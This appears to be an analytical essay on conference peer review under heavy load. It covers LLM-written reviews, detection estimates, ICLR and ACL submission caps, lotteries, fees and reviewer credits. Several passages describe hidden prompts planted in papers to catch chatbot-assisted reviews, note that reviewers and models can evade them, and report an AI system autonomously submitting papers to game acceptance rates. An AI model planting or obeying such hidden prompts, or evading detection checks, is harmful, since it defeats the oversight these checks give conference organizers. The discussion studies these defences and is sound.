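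Many authors were upset to receive a high reviewing load after requesting a low maximum on a form. The form applied only to volunteers, which the organizers conceded they hadn't made clear. They refused to reduce anyone's compulsory load because they didn't expect to find volunteers to take over the papers. Authors who felt unable to do the reviewing could withdraw their submissions, and the organizers waived the usual penalty so that they could resubmit in the next cycle. Withdrawing still meant a delay, which could be a problem for a student who needed a publication soon.

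Reviewers in this cycle had more work, less experience and almost no way to decline. If required reviewing pushes people toward LLMs, it should have done so here. But the organizers give no figures on AI use in their letter, and Gusev's data don't include ACL Rolling Review, so these sources don't show whether it did. The cycle is still good evidence that required reviewing can fail to keep up with submissions.

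ACL Rolling Review could use its own records to test whether a higher reviewing load leads to more AI use. Many people presumably reviewed in both January and May, so the organizers could run one detector on both sets of reviews and check whether AI text increased more among reviewers whose load rose than among those whose load stayed the same. The January reviews would provide a baseline for each person's LLM use, and four months is short enough to limit the effect of better models. Few authors could have adjusted their submissions to avoid the higher load, because it came as a surprise. The organizers could examine the newly qualified reviewers separately to see whether inexperience mattered.

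### Reviews written close to the deadline

The best-known evidence for time pressure comes from reviews that people wrote in 2023. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated how much of the text at four conferences an LLM had written or substantially changed. They didn't try to classify individual reviews. They measured how often particular adjectives, such as "commendable" and "meticulous", appeared in human reviews from before ChatGPT and in reviews that an LLM had written. They then treated the new reviews as a mixture of the two kinds of text:

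(1 − α) × human text + α × LLM text

The estimate is the value of α that best fits the adjectives in the new reviews. On test mixtures with a known share of LLM text, it was off by less than 2.4 percentage points. Using ChatGPT to proofread reviews hardly changed the estimate, but using an LLM to expand outlines into full reviews did change it.

α was 10.6% for ICLR 2024 and 9.1% for NeurIPS 2023. Neither conference required authors to review at the time, so the duty can't have been necessary for AI use even in machine learning. The highest estimate was 16.9%, for the language processing conference EMNLP. Liang and colleagues suggest that its reviewers may simply have known LLMs better in those early days.

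α was also higher among reviews that people submitted within three days of the deadline. Liang and colleagues call the difference "small but consistent" and suggest that reviewers may have been trying to save time. Procrastination could produce the same pattern, and since early reviews contained LLM text too, a last-minute rush can account for only part of the total.

Estimated LLM use was also higher among reviewers who wrote fewer replies in the discussion with authors. Liang and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may have used an LLM to avoid engaging with the paper, or may have agreed to more reviews than they could manage and relied on an LLM to keep up.

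No later study seems to have repeated the deadline test, and the result may no longer hold. In 2023 LLMs were new, and some people may have tried them only when they were desperate. If reviewers now use one from the start, early and late reviews could look much the same. A new test would take little work, because Gusev has published the MELD score of every review in the sample. Matching those scores with submission times could show whether the pattern still appears at ICLR.

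### Journals, where reviewers can refuse

AI use is common in journal reviewing, where a conference-style duty can't explain it because editors invite reviewers, who are free to decline. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and reported in *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025) that 53% of reviewers use AI tools.

That wording is probably too strong. In a companion article, *AI in peer review* (2025), Frontiers describes the same 53% as people who "have tried" AI during peer review. The article also reports regular use by 61% of reviewers with up to five years of experience and 45% of those with more than 15. The average of these two figures is exactly 53%, so all three may come from one question, and it is unclear whether that question was about regular use or a single attempt. Most of these reviewers used AI for surface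 tasks such as polishing and summarizing. Only about 19% used it to examine methods, statistics or arguments.

Reviewers in the physical sciences reported less AI use. In IOP Publishing's *AI and Peer Review 2025*, 113 of 348 respondents (32%) had ever used an AI tool for reviewing. Of these, 73 had used one to improve the flow and grammar of a finished review and 46 to digest or summarize the article. Only six had uploaded a full article and asked for a review. One respondent commented that a system based on voluntary work is vulnerable to AI because reviewers need help with the workload, which suggests that reviewers may take on too much even when they can refuse requests.

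At ICML 2026, 91.5% of surveyed reviewers under the permissive policy had used an LLM in a single cycle, far more than in either journal survey. Required reviewing might explain some of that gap. But the ICML survey was a year later, and machine learning researchers work with LLMs every day. The rules also differ: *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger et al., 2026) compared reviewer policies at 111 leading AI conferences and medical journals and found substantial differences between the two fields.

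Detectors don't rely on reviewers to admit using AI. Shen and Wang trained the same kind of model on reviews from ICLR and from the journal *Nature Communications*. It classified 7.3% of ICLR reviews as AI-generated in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025, compared with 1.7% and 12.3% at the journal. The journal's 2025 figure is based on 50 flagged reviews out of 406, so chance alone could move it by about three percentage points either way. Shen and Wang labeled ICLR reviews by conference year, but reviewers wrote those for ICLR 2025 in late 2024, so the gap between reviews from the same months was probably wider. Requiring authors to review may have encouraged AI use at ICLR, but the gap could also exist because machine learning researchers adopted LLMs sooner.

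Gusev's larger journal samples suggest the opposite. For 2024 to 2026, MELD flagged 31.4% of reviews at the PLOS journals and 29.3% at F1000 and its sister platforms. The closest ICLR reviews in time are those for the 2025 and 2026 conferences, written in late 2024 and late 2025. MELD's average for those two years is 31.2%, almost the same as for PLOS. GigaCheck flagged about 23% of reviews in both journal groups, compared with 16% at ICLR.

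Rates vary between journals. MELD flagged 21.3% of reviews at the geoscience publisher Copernicus, 16.9% at BMC Medicine and 11.5% at the physics publisher SciPost. None of them can compel authors to review as ICLR does, but the rate at Copernicus is nearly twice the rate at SciPost. Differences between fields, or in how well reviewers write English, could therefore easily hide a moderate effect of required reviewing in any comparison between a journal and a conference. A fairer comparison would follow the same researchers as they review for both, but editors and organizers would have to share reviewers' identities.

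## Proposals to reduce the number of papers under review

Many of the reviewers ICML surveyed in July 2026 wanted to be assigned fewer papers. By ICML's figures, lowering the average load from 5.2 papers to four with the same reviewers would have meant cutting reviews per paper in the main track from 3.8 to 2.9, or reviewing about 24% fewer papers.

Fewer reviews per paper make decisions less reliable. The random error in an average score is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of reviews, so going from 3.8 to 2.9 reviews per paper would increase the error by about 15%. Conferences have mostly tried to limit the number of papers instead.

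The effect of these proposals on reviewer workload depends as much on which papers they remove as on how many. When one of a paper's authors serves as a reviewer, that author writes more reviews than the paper needs. If the conference rejects the paper before review and the author no longer reviews, the load on the other reviewers rises slightly. Removing a paper with no author qualified to review always reduces their load.

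### ICLR's limits for 2027

For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited each author to 20 papers, of which at most one may lack an eligible reciprocal reviewer. According to ICLR's author guidelines, one accepted paper at any of 25 listed conferences and journals makes an author eligible. ICLR planned to warn authors who were over either limit when they submitted their abstracts, and to desk-reject randomly chosen papers by authors still over it at the final deadline. The reviewing duty stayed the same as in 2026.

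A student who has never published at a listed venue can submit only one paper with co-authors who haven't either. Papers she writes with an eligible professor don't count toward that limit, but they do count toward the 20.

Conferences limited papers per author before the March 2026 rejections. *Accept More, Reject Less* (Li, Song and Zhang, 2025) lists CVPR, AAAI, IJCAI and several other conferences that had such limits in 2025. The newcomer limit is more recent, and CVPR has copied it for 2027, alongside its existing cap of 25 papers per author.

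ICLR's chairs based the newcomer limit on data from the 2026 conference. They counted authors as qualified reviewers if they were on the program committee, and about 20% of submissions had no such author. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these submissions and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with a qualified reviewer among their authors. About 40% of the submissions with no qualified reviewer among their authors had an author who had submitted more than one such paper.

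The percentages are rough. ICLR's retrospective lists 19,525 valid submissions and 779 desk rejections in 2026. A quarter of 20% of those submissions would be about 980, more than the total number of desk rejections, so either the chairs rounded up or the two counts cover different sets of papers.

Even so, these figures allow an estimate of how much the limit would have reduced reviewing. About 3,900 papers had no reviewer among their authors, and about 1,560 of those had an author with several such papers. If each of these authors had exactly two, the limit would have removed half of the 1,560, or 4% of all submissions. If most had many, it would have removed nearly all of them, or 8%. Some would have been desk-rejected before reaching reviewers, so the number of reviews would have fallen by more like 3% to 6%. ICLR's reviewers wrote 4.2 reviews each on average, so at most one reviewer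 in four would have had one fewer paper to review.

The limit of 20 probably reduces submissions even less. The chairs report that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. If ICLR had as many authors per submission as ICML, that is at most 120 people. If they averaged 25 papers each, the limit would have removed no more than 600 papers, about 3% of submissions. The real number would be lower, because some of these people co-author the same papers and a professor can comply by taking their name off a paper that someone else then submits.

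The chairs adopted the limit of 20 to stop people from flooding the conference with worthless papers, and to stop newcomers from getting around their own limit by adding an eligible co-author to large numbers of papers. Reducing the number of reviews was not their main aim.

### Objections to the limits

The newcomer limit is hardest on people with good work but no record at the listed venues. The chairs acknowledge that many papers without a reviewer were excellent. ICLR accepted 27.4% of papers overall, which implies a rate of roughly 15% for reviewed papers from this group and 30% for the others. At those rates, the limit would have removed roughly 90 to 175 of the more than 5,000 papers accepted at the 2026 conference. The loss would be smaller if authors could tell which of their papers was best and submitted that one.

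The chairs reply that they are not trying to select people by credentials. They say first-time authors will benefit too, because every paper should get a fairer reading when reviewers have less to do. However, a saving of 3% to 6% is small and may not make a noticeable difference.

The newcomer limit can also apply to established researchers from other fields. A statistician or biologist with decades of publications may have none at the 25 venues. The chairs acknowledge this, and also that the limit can affect junior researchers with several good papers that earlier conferences rejected after poor reviews. They invite authors to suggest missing venues, but mainly argue that the burden on everyone else would be worse without the limit.

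Gift authorship is a more serious problem because it could undo the policy. An eligible researcher can lift the limit on a newcomer's paper by becoming a co-author without contributing anything. The chairs admit that they have created this incentive. They are watching for such deals, have asked people to report them, and trust senior researchers to refuse them.

The reviewing duty offers little protection against people lending their names to many papers. ICLR requires anyone with three or more papers to review at least six, but its guidelines don't limit how many papers one registered reviewer can cover. Someone who lent their name to 20 papers would have to write only six reviews, while those papers would need about 78. ICML's limit of two papers per named reviewer would force them to find other reviewers for the remaining 18.

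The chairs largely agree with critics that a limit of 20 papers per author is far too high. They can hardly imagine one person contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, and write that a much smaller number would have been defensible. They chose 20 to protect junior researchers, who often can't decide whether the head of their group is a co-author. With a limit of five, for example, a student could lose a paper because her supervisor had put his name on too many others. No author had more than 20 papers accepted in 2026, so the chairs expect even very productive groups to lose little.

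The best argument against any limit on papers per author is that the penalty falls on everyone who wrote the rejected paper. Random rejection makes this worse than it has to be. If two professors have 21 papers each and wrote one of them together, rejecting the joint paper brings both within the limit, but random rejection will usually remove two papers. Using 11 years of ICLR data, Li and colleagues estimated that a better method could avoid up to 19% of desk rejections. ICLR's early warning should help too, because it gives authors time to choose which papers to withdraw.

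### Submissions to ICLR 2027

The limits did not keep ICLR 2027 small. In a social media post, Hiemstra (2026) puts the number of submissions at 60,000, about three times the 2026 total. The post includes a screenshot in which Denny Zhou writes that ICLR 2027 received more submissions than all earlier years combined. The screenshot also has a table that ends at 55,972, which must be the running total through 2026. The yearly counts of ICLR papers in *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (Tang, Handfield and Garcia, 2026) add up to 35,613 for 2017 to 2025, and the 2026 conference brings the sum to about 55,100. The first four conferences were small and could account for most of the remaining difference.

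ICLR has not confirmed the figure of 60,000, and not all of those submissions went through review. Gusev found 40,559 papers with at least three reviews, still twice as many as the year before. The rest may include abstracts without a finished paper, withdrawals, desk rejections and papers with only one or two reviews.

Submissions might have risen even more without the limits, but nobody has published how many papers ICLR rejected for exceeding them. Submissions may have grown because most of the additional newcomers submitted a single paper, which the limit allows. The chairs had expected a much higher share of papers to lack a qualified reviewer in 2027.

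It is too early to judge how the limits affected reviews. ICLR plans to announce its decisions on 16 December 2026. When the first reviews came out in early November, the Chinese technology site 机器之心 collected complaints about them in *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026). One review opened with "Certainly! Here is a review of the paper", a phrase typical of chatbots. Another reviewer admitted lacking the background to assess the paper, and its author blamed the assignment process instead of the reviewer. These are a few examples that people chose to post, but they don't suggest that the limits solved the problem.

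Hiemstra's own, more radical proposal is for conferences to stop taking submissions and only invite speakers. Papers would go online instead. This would end reviewing for conferences, and employers and funders would lose the judgment of quality they now get from it.

### ACL Rolling Review's cap and lottery

ACL Rolling Review chose a different approach, limiting submissions, after its reviewing load jumped in May 2026. It wrote in its June letter that the ACL was considering such limits for the first time in its history, and the ACL had approved them by September. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) applies to submissions from October 2026, starting with the NAACL and COLING conferences.

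ICLR limits submissions and then divides the reviews among the reviewers it has. ACL Rolling Review will work out how many papers its reviewers can handle and review only that many. Each submission must name a qualified person who will review or serve as an area chair, and one person can support at most two submissions. Submissions without such a person enter a lottery for any remaining capacity, and the organizers desk-reject those not selected.

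| | Papers per author | Papers without a qualified reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 20 | One per author |
| CVPR 2027 | 25 | One per author |
| ACL Rolling Review, from October 2026 | 20, with at most 5 as first author | Lottery for spare capacity |

In May, 38% of submissions, or about 6,500, came from authors with no available publication record. Assuming three reviews per paper, the 10,636 reviewers would have had about three papers each without these submissions, instead of 4.8. That is a far bigger reduction than ICLR could expect from its newcomer limit.

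ACL Rolling Review considered giving every newcomer one free submission, a rule close to ICLR's, but rejected the idea because its data showed that most authors of papers that contributed no reviewer had submitted only one paper. The limit would therefore have left most of those papers in the system. If ICLR's newcomers behave the same way, its limit will have little effect in 2027.

The lottery's effect on workload depends on the capacity the organizers set. With the May numbers and four papers per reviewer, about 55% of the unsupported papers would have won a place. With five per reviewer, all of them would have, and the load would have been the same as without a lottery. ACL Rolling Review sets a maximum of ten reviews for someone who supports two submissions, or five per submission. At that maximum, the policy could have let in every paper from May. The lottery will reduce reviewers'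 work only if the organizers set the capacity well below the maximum and accept that many papers will not be reviewed.

The policy also makes the duty to review stricter. A team with no qualified author can nominate an outsider, who must vouch that the paper is good enough to be considered at a leading conference. This reduces the temptation to add a qualified person as an author, although reviewing on a team's behalf could become a favor that people trade. A reviewer who has an emergency must find a willing and suitable replacement, or ACL Rolling Review will desk-reject every submission they vouched for or co-authored. ICML didn't list the option of finding a replacement for its reviewers in 2026, but someone who has just fallen ill may be unable to find one and might use an LLM instead.

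The policy's firm cap should reduce LLM use if people use LLMs because they have too many papers to review. But the new penalties could increase it if people use them because they never wanted to review, or can't stop reviewing when their circumstances change. ACL Rolling Review has also loosened its qualification criteria to bring in more reviewers, and it plans to match newcomers with mentors.

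### A lottery that authors enter by choice

Tang and colleagues ask whether authors would voluntarily reduce the reviewing burden. In their model, authors can accept a small risk that the conference will throw out their paper at random before review. They present the model as a thought experiment, not a policy for conferences to adopt.

Each author has one paper, with a true quality anywhere between 0 and 1. The editor sees only a review score, which differs from the true quality by a random error, and accepts the 10% of papers with the highest scores. The error gets smaller when fewer papers reach review:

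error = σ × w^β

Here σ is the typical error when reviewers have to read everything, w is the share of papers that reach them, and β determines how much a lighter burden improves their accuracy. An author's payoff is

b × P × Q + s × Q − c × q × (1 − P)

P is the chance that the author's paper passes both the lottery and the review, q is the quality of that paper, and Q is the average quality of accepted papers. b is how much the author values being published, s is how much they care about the quality of the field's literature, and c is how much they mind rejection.

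An author with a weak paper has almost no chance of acceptance, so they lose little by entering the lottery. Entering also slightly improves the reviews of other papers, which raises Q. An author with a strong paper has much more to lose. Tang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, authors enter if and only if their paper is below a certain quality.

In a simulation with 100 authors who gave equal weight to publication and to the quality of the literature, 36 entered a lottery with a 10% risk. The average quality of accepted papers rose from about 0.77 to 0.80, and would have reached 0.84 if a planner had chosen who entered.

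On average, this lottery removed fewer than four papers out of 100. Such a small reduction helped so much only because Tang and colleagues set β at 8. At that value, removing 3.6% of the papers cuts the error by a quarter. They chose a high value to make the mechanism visible. When they estimated β from ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025, they got 0.06, at which the same reduction cuts the error by about 0.2%.

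They regard 0.06 as a lower bound, partly because ICLR collected more reviews per paper as it grew, which hid some of the added noise. They also used conference size as a proxy for load per reviewer, but the reviewer pool grew too, so the estimate doesn't show that load has no effect on reviews. Agreement among reviewers also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since reviewers who take their criticisms from the same LLM might agree more and still be wrong.

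But in the model, a lottery that includes every paper improves quality only if the effect is much larger. At a conference with ICLR's level of noise, β would have to be about 1 or more at a 10% acceptance rate, and more than 20 at acceptance rates of 20% and 32%. ICLR and ICML accept more than a quarter of their papers, so rejecting papers at random from the whole pool would almost certainly do more harm than good there. A lottery limited to weak papers is more promising, but it depends on authors recognizing that their papers are weak.

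Conference size is another obstacle. In the simulations, the gain from voluntary entry fell by about half when the number of authors rose from 100 to 500, because each person's decision mattered less. At a conference with tens of thousands of papers, one more entry would not noticeably affect anyone's reviews. Tang and colleagues suggest splitting very large conferences into tracks small enough for people to feel responsible for them.

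### Submission fees and fixed numbers of acceptances

A submission fee makes authors pay for some of the work their papers create. In *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming*, Shan, Gao and colleagues (2026) favor a small fee and report that IJCAI adopted a fee for 2026. Tang and colleagues date IJCAI's announcement to November 2025, four months before ICML's rejections.

A submission fee is appealing because it weighs most on papers that are unlikely to be accepted. If the fee were $100, an author with a 30% chance of acceptance would pay about $330 per accepted paper, and one with a 15% chance would pay about $670. Shan and colleagues cite systems that generate a complete paper for between $2 and $15, so a $100 fee would also multiply the cost of submitting such papers in bulk. The conference could spend the revenue on its reviewers.

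A fee that is trivial for a company laboratory would be an obstacle for a student without funding. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this, but offer no data on whether fees reduce submissions. IJCAI could provide some by comparing its submissions before and after it introduced its fee, though growth in the field would make the fee's effect harder to measure.

Shan and colleagues worry mainly about people submitting junk papers to help their other papers get accepted. Conferences tend to keep their acceptance rates stable, so more submissions mean more acceptances. If a conference accepts 25% of submissions and someone adds one hopeless paper for every three genuine ones, the genuine papers' acceptance rate rises to 33%. To remove the incentive, a conference could announce a range for the number of papers it will accept, regardless of how many are submitted. Shan and colleagues found in a test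 that an AI system could write a paper, register an account and submit. They don't document anyone doing this to manipulate acceptance rates, so the proposal guards against a possible attack and would not have reduced reviewers' workload in 2026.

### Early rejection and two-stage review

Area chairs could reject hopeless papers before reviewers see them. Conferences already desk-reject some papers, and CVPR's 2027 rules include a desk-rejection category for papers that reviewers cannot meaningfully assess. The program chairs make or confirm the decision.

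Screening papers before review could save more time than it takes. An ICML area chair with 14 papers who spent 20 minutes on each would need less than five hours. If a review takes four hours, each paper rejected at this stage saves about 15 hours of reviewing, so screening saves time overall if area chairs reject more than one paper in 45. But they would have to do this in addition to supervising more than 50 reviews each.

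Shan and colleagues oppose a separate screening phase for suspected AI-written papers, partly because it would move the work to people already overloaded. They also expect quick judgments to be unfair to authors who used an LLM only to correct their English, and they think people who mass-produce papers would soon learn to pass the screening. These objections are weaker if area chairs look for missing experiments or incoherent claims instead of signs of AI writing.

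They prefer two-stage review, which AAAI had already adopted for its 2026 conference before the ICML rejections. Reviewers first check every paper for fundamental flaws, and only papers that pass go on to further discussion and an author reply. If each paper got two reviews and the better half then got two more, the average would fall from four reviews to three. That 25% cut is about what ICML needed to bring its load down to four papers per reviewer, and people would still have read every submission. But half of the papers would get a decision based on only two reviews, so one careless or machine-written review could do more harm.

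### ICML's rule on thin papers and its plans for 2027

Before the March rejections, Agarwal and colleagues introduced a rule for ICML 2026 against "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on the same theme. ICML treats all submissions by the same author as prior work, so an author can't present the same idea as new in two papers. If two submissions are on related topics, each must cite and discuss the other, and the authors must supply anonymous copies. ICML could desk-reject the papers that broke the rule, or everything their authors had submitted.

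The rule works only if somebody notices the overlap, and checking it gives reviewers more to read. Submissions doubled in the rule's first year, but its effect is unknown because the chairs haven't published how many papers they rejected under it.

As of early December 2026, ICML does not appear to have published its 2027 rules, and it could still add limits like ICLR's. At least 27% of its 2026 submissions added nobody to the reviewer pool, but that figure includes second papers by people who were already reviewing, which a newcomer limit wouldn't affect. To estimate how much such a limit would reduce submissions, ICML would have to count the papers that had no qualified author, and how many of those came from people who had submitted several.

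## Proposals to change reviewers' penalties, rewards and tools

Limits on submissions are meant to give reviewers less to read. Other proposals would not limit the number of papers, but would use penalties, rewards, clearer rules or approved AI tools to change how people review them. Some would have an AI system write its own review, which would reduce the work only if it replaced a human review.

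### The dispute over ICML's penalty

ICML's chairs defended the March rejections on the grounds that the reviewers had broken an explicit agreement to work without an LLM. Agarwal and colleagues argued that a field changing this quickly has to protect its members' trust in each other. They conceded that reviewers fall short in many other ways, with or without AI, and that they had acted on only one of them. By this reasoning, the penalty should depend on whether a reviewer broke the agreement, however excellent or careless the review was. That made the rule easier to apply, but it didn't help authors who received a bad review from a human.

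In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, reported "overwhelming support" among researchers, saying people were tired of reviewers who pasted in AI text without making any effort. Shah led the project, so he is not neutral, but some respondents to ICML's July survey wanted even harsher penalties. They suggested multi-year bans on reviewing or submitting for people who wrote poor or clearly LLM-generated reviews. Kim and colleagues don't report how many held this view, and they excluded the reviewers ICML had caught, who were the most likely to object.

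Reviewers who want to avoid the penalty next time can ask for the permissive policy. ICML punished nobody for a hidden-phrase match under that policy, so these reviewers could keep reviewing as before at much less risk. Recorded violations would then fall without any drop in AI use.

If too many reviewers insisted on the permissive policy, authors who wanted reviews without AI might not get them, but ICML had a large margin in 2026. It needed about 2,000 reviewers under the ban beyond those who had asked for it, and 8,387 had accepted either policy. It would have run short only if more than three quarters of those 8,387 had insisted on the permissive policy, and some couldn't have, because their own papers required the ban.

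Fairness to co-authors is a harder problem. ICML had more than three times as many authors as submissions, so the average paper had at least three authors. If the rejected papers were typical, the 497 rejections affected at least 1,000 co-authors of the named reviewers, counting a person once for each rejected paper.

In ICML's favor, the rules had warned these co-authors, and their team had chosen the reviewer. If only the reviewer were penalized, teams would have less reason to nominate someone conscientious. But the co-authors could not properly supervise the reviewing, because reviewers must keep submissions confidential. A student whose supervisor was the named reviewer may have had no say in the choice, and may have needed the paper more than the supervisor did. Banning the reviewer from submitting the following year would spare the current co-authors, although anyone planning a paper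 with that reviewer would have to wait or leave them out.

Reciprocal reviewers also lost their paper whether they had one flagged review or five. Zhong compares desk rejection to a felony charge and argues that conferences also need lighter penalties for lesser offenses. In 2025, CVPR rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors had abandoned their reviews or written extremely poor ones. Zhong thinks conferences can use such a severe penalty only in blatant cases that are easy to prove, which leaves most bad reviews unpunished.

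Penalties can influence people who have time to review properly but would rather not. They don't give anyone more time.

### Hidden prompts at NeurIPS

NeurIPS 2026 used a similar hidden-phrase check. Its handbook requires reviewers to keep submissions confidential, and the organizers allow reviewers to use chatbots for background research but not to upload papers to them. A match should therefore be evidence of a forbidden upload, whatever the reviewer wanted the chatbot to do.

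The phrases The Transmitter quotes are much more ordinary than a random draw from a large dictionary would usually produce. A human reviewer could easily write one of them, "The claims of the paper". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in her own submission. If NeurIPS used the same stock phrases in every paper, finding them in a review would be much weaker evidence of AI use than at ICML, where each paper had its own random pair. The NeurIPS organizers declined to discuss the details because doing so would make the check less effective, so it isn't clear what they counted as proof.

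The prompts also misled at least one honest reviewer. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover with eight papers to review, converts some PDFs to Word files, which made the hidden text in one paper visible. He assumed that the authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers and initially rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection after finding a prompt in a second paper and reading about the check on Reddit. NeurIPS told reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalize the papers, but others may have made the same assumption as Auer without telling anyone.

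Auer objected more broadly that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship between a conference and its reviewers. Atito called the prompts a poor mechanism and thought people blamed reviewers too much because reviewers' failures are the visible ones. Shah, who had shared ICML's method with NeurIPS, still considered such checks workable.

Hidden prompts only address detection, and they will probably catch fewer people each year. Zhong expects this to happen as more reviewers learn about them. Several respondents to ICML's July survey praised the check but thought it was already obsolete because reviewers and newer models can get around it.

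### Awards and free registration

ICML also tried to encourage good reviewing with rewards. It gave Gold awards and free registration to the top quarter of its 2026 reviewers, and Silver awards to another quarter. The Gold awards would amount to nearly 4,500 free registrations, compared with the roughly 1,900 that Zhong estimates for NeurIPS 2025.

Rewards such as free registration may persuade someone to write a better review, but they don't reduce the number of papers to review. Free registration is also worth little to people whose employer pays for it or who don't plan to attend.

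The awards don't seem to have gone mainly to people who followed the AI rules. When Kim and colleagues corrected for the large share of Gold winners in the July survey, the rates of admitted violations barely changed. If Silver winners and reviewers without an award behaved alike, the corrected and uncorrected rates imply that about 20% of Gold winners broke the ban, compared with about 25% of the others. Under the permissive policy, the same calculation implies that forbidden use was slightly more common among Gold winners than among everyone else.

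Awards based on area chairs' ratings may favor reviewers who use LLMs. At ICML, an extra 1,000 characters in a review was associated with a rating 0.2 standard deviations higher, and LLMs make it easy to write longer reviews. The effect was probably small in 2026, because allowing LLMs lengthened reviews by only about 200 characters.

### Credits that reviewers can spend

Zhong proposes a currency called OpenReview Points, named after the website that many machine learning conferences use for reviewing. People would earn points by reviewing and spend them at any participating conference. The values in the table are Zhong's examples, not recommendations.

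| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Complete a standard review | Earn 1 |
| Complete an emergency review | Earn 2 |
| Be named an outstanding reviewer | Earn 3 more |
| Opt out of an assigned reviewing duty | Spend 5 |
| Exempt a co-author from reciprocal reviewing | Spend 10 |
| Get an additional expert reviewer for a disputed paper | Spend 50 |
| Get free conference registration | Spend 100 |

Suppose a doctoral student reviews five papers at each of two conferences in a year, writes one emergency review and is named an outstanding reviewer once. She earns 10 + 2 + 3 = 15 points. She could use them to opt out of one duty the following year and exempt a co-author from another. If she saved all her points instead, she would need almost seven years at this rate to earn free registration.

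Zhong also suggests a refundable deposit of perhaps 10 points per submission. Authors would get it back if the paper was accepted or at least a reasonable attempt, and would lose it if, for example, every reviewer gave it a very low score. The student would need 20 points to submit two papers, more than she earned all year. Zhong would give newcomers some points to start with and refund their first few deposits in full.

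These prices could not all work at a conference like ICML. Its 90,822 main-track reviews would have earned reviewers roughly 91,000 points, plus bonuses, while a 10-point deposit on each of the 23,918 papers would have tied up about 239,000. Free registration for a quarter of the reviewers would have required nearly 450,000 points. Zhong advises first working out how many rewards a conference can afford, then setting prices to match.

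Points would make the reviewing duty easier only for reviewers who have enough of them. ICML's 2026 rules gave an experienced reviewer who had a bad month no way to decline. With points, that reviewer could opt out and would have less reason to hand the papers to an LLM. But a first-time reviewer who falls ill may not have saved enough points, despite needing an exemption as much as anyone. For that reviewer, the duty would be as strict as before and could feel less fair, because others could use points to opt out.

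Someone must also do the work of those who opt out. If a tenth of ICML's reviewers had bought exemptions and nobody had replaced them, the average load for the rest would have risen from 5.2 papers to 5.8. Zhong replies that people willing to spend many points to avoid reviewing would probably have reviewed badly, and that those points could attract others who have time. Researchers with no paper at the conference currently have little reason to review for it, and points would give them one.

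Credits mainly address people's willingness to review. The exemptions let people buy their way out of reviewing, which moves the work to others. Credits would reduce the total reviewing workload only if the deposit discouraged weak submissions, and nobody has tested whether it would.

Awarding points for each review could also make AI use more attractive, because an LLM would let people collect points quickly. Zhong would therefore limit how many reviews can earn a person points, require more points for rewards that someone claims repeatedly, and prohibit selling or giving away points. Reviewers could also lose points for poor work if the area chair and nearly all the paper's other reviewers agreed, and they could appeal the decision. This would penalize bad reviews whether or not an LLM wrote them, which ICML's check could not do. But it would give area chairs another task, and reviewers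 might hesitate to vote against each other or might punish someone for an unpopular opinion.

Zhong has no experimental results and acknowledges that ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR rarely coordinate their rules. A single conference could still start by using points to distribute the free registrations it already gives away, then compare the reviews with those of earlier years.

### Guidance, disclosure and approved tools

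Kim and colleagues conclude that guidance and incentives may work better than strict rules that conferences can't enforce. Their survey respondents asked for worked examples, lists of dos and don'ts, and a set of approved prompts.

Better guidance would take little effort to produce, and a single worked example could settle a question that the permissive policy left open, such as whether an LLM may check a proof. Guidance would probably help reviewers under the ban much less, and it doesn't address reviewers' workload or willingness.

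Another idea is for reviewers to disclose how they used AI. Kim and colleagues suggest a form on which a reviewer could write, for example, that an LLM had helped verify a particular theorem. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, responds to the ICML rejections with a five-level scale:

1. The LLM corrected grammar and improved the wording.
2. It wrote routine passages that the reviewer would have written anyway.
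3. It explained or summarized difficult material.
4. It suggested possible flaws or missing citations, which the reviewer then checked.
5. It wrote the review and its verdict.

The essay argues that a ban makes reviewers hide their AI use, whereas disclosure lets others judge how much of a review came from a human. At level 4, reviewers should expect to justify their reasoning and keep a record of what they did. Level 5 would attract extra scrutiny but would not automatically count as misconduct.

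A disclosure form works only if reviewers fill it in honestly. The essay acknowledges that overloaded reviewers might understate their AI use, but argues that few would because conferences can punish dishonesty. ICML's experience suggests this is too optimistic. Even in an anonymous survey, far fewer reviewers admitted breaking the ban than the text classifier's results suggest broke it. Reviewers would presumably admit less on a form with their name on it, especially if the answer could get their paper rejected. Disclosure would mostly help conferences learn about AI use by people who have no reason to hide it.

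Conferences could learn more about how reviewers use LLMs by providing the LLM themselves. Many survey respondents wanted a model that keeps papers private and handles only approved tasks, and some wanted the conference to log its use. Providing one would give all reviewers the same access and spare them from judging which commercial services meet the privacy rules. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers could still use another chatbot. Those who want an LLM to write the whole review would have a strong reason to do so.

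NeurIPS built an LLM into OpenReview for an experiment at its 2026 conference. For each paper, it randomly assigned participating reviewers to work without help, with an LLM and minimal guidance, or with an LLM and more structured guidance. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that area chairs rated the reviews without knowing which kind they were reading.

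NeurIPS randomized by paper, so the same person could review one paper with the LLM and another without it. This separates the tool's effect from the reviewer's habits better than ICML's experiment, which gave each reviewer one policy for all papers. But participation was voluntary, and some people may have used their own LLM for papers they were supposed to review without one. NeurIPS does not appear to have published results yet.

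Other tools comment on a review that a person has already drafted. In a randomized study of more than 20,000 ICLR 2025 reviews, 27% of the reviewers who received automated feedback revised their text. Kim and colleagues report that the reviews became longer and that evaluators found them more informative without knowing which ones had received feedback. ACL Rolling Review offered a similar tool in its overloaded May 2026 cycle. *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* explains that reviewers could choose to paste in the weaknesses they had listed and get comments. The tool had improved reviews in earlier trials, but only as measured by the tool itself.

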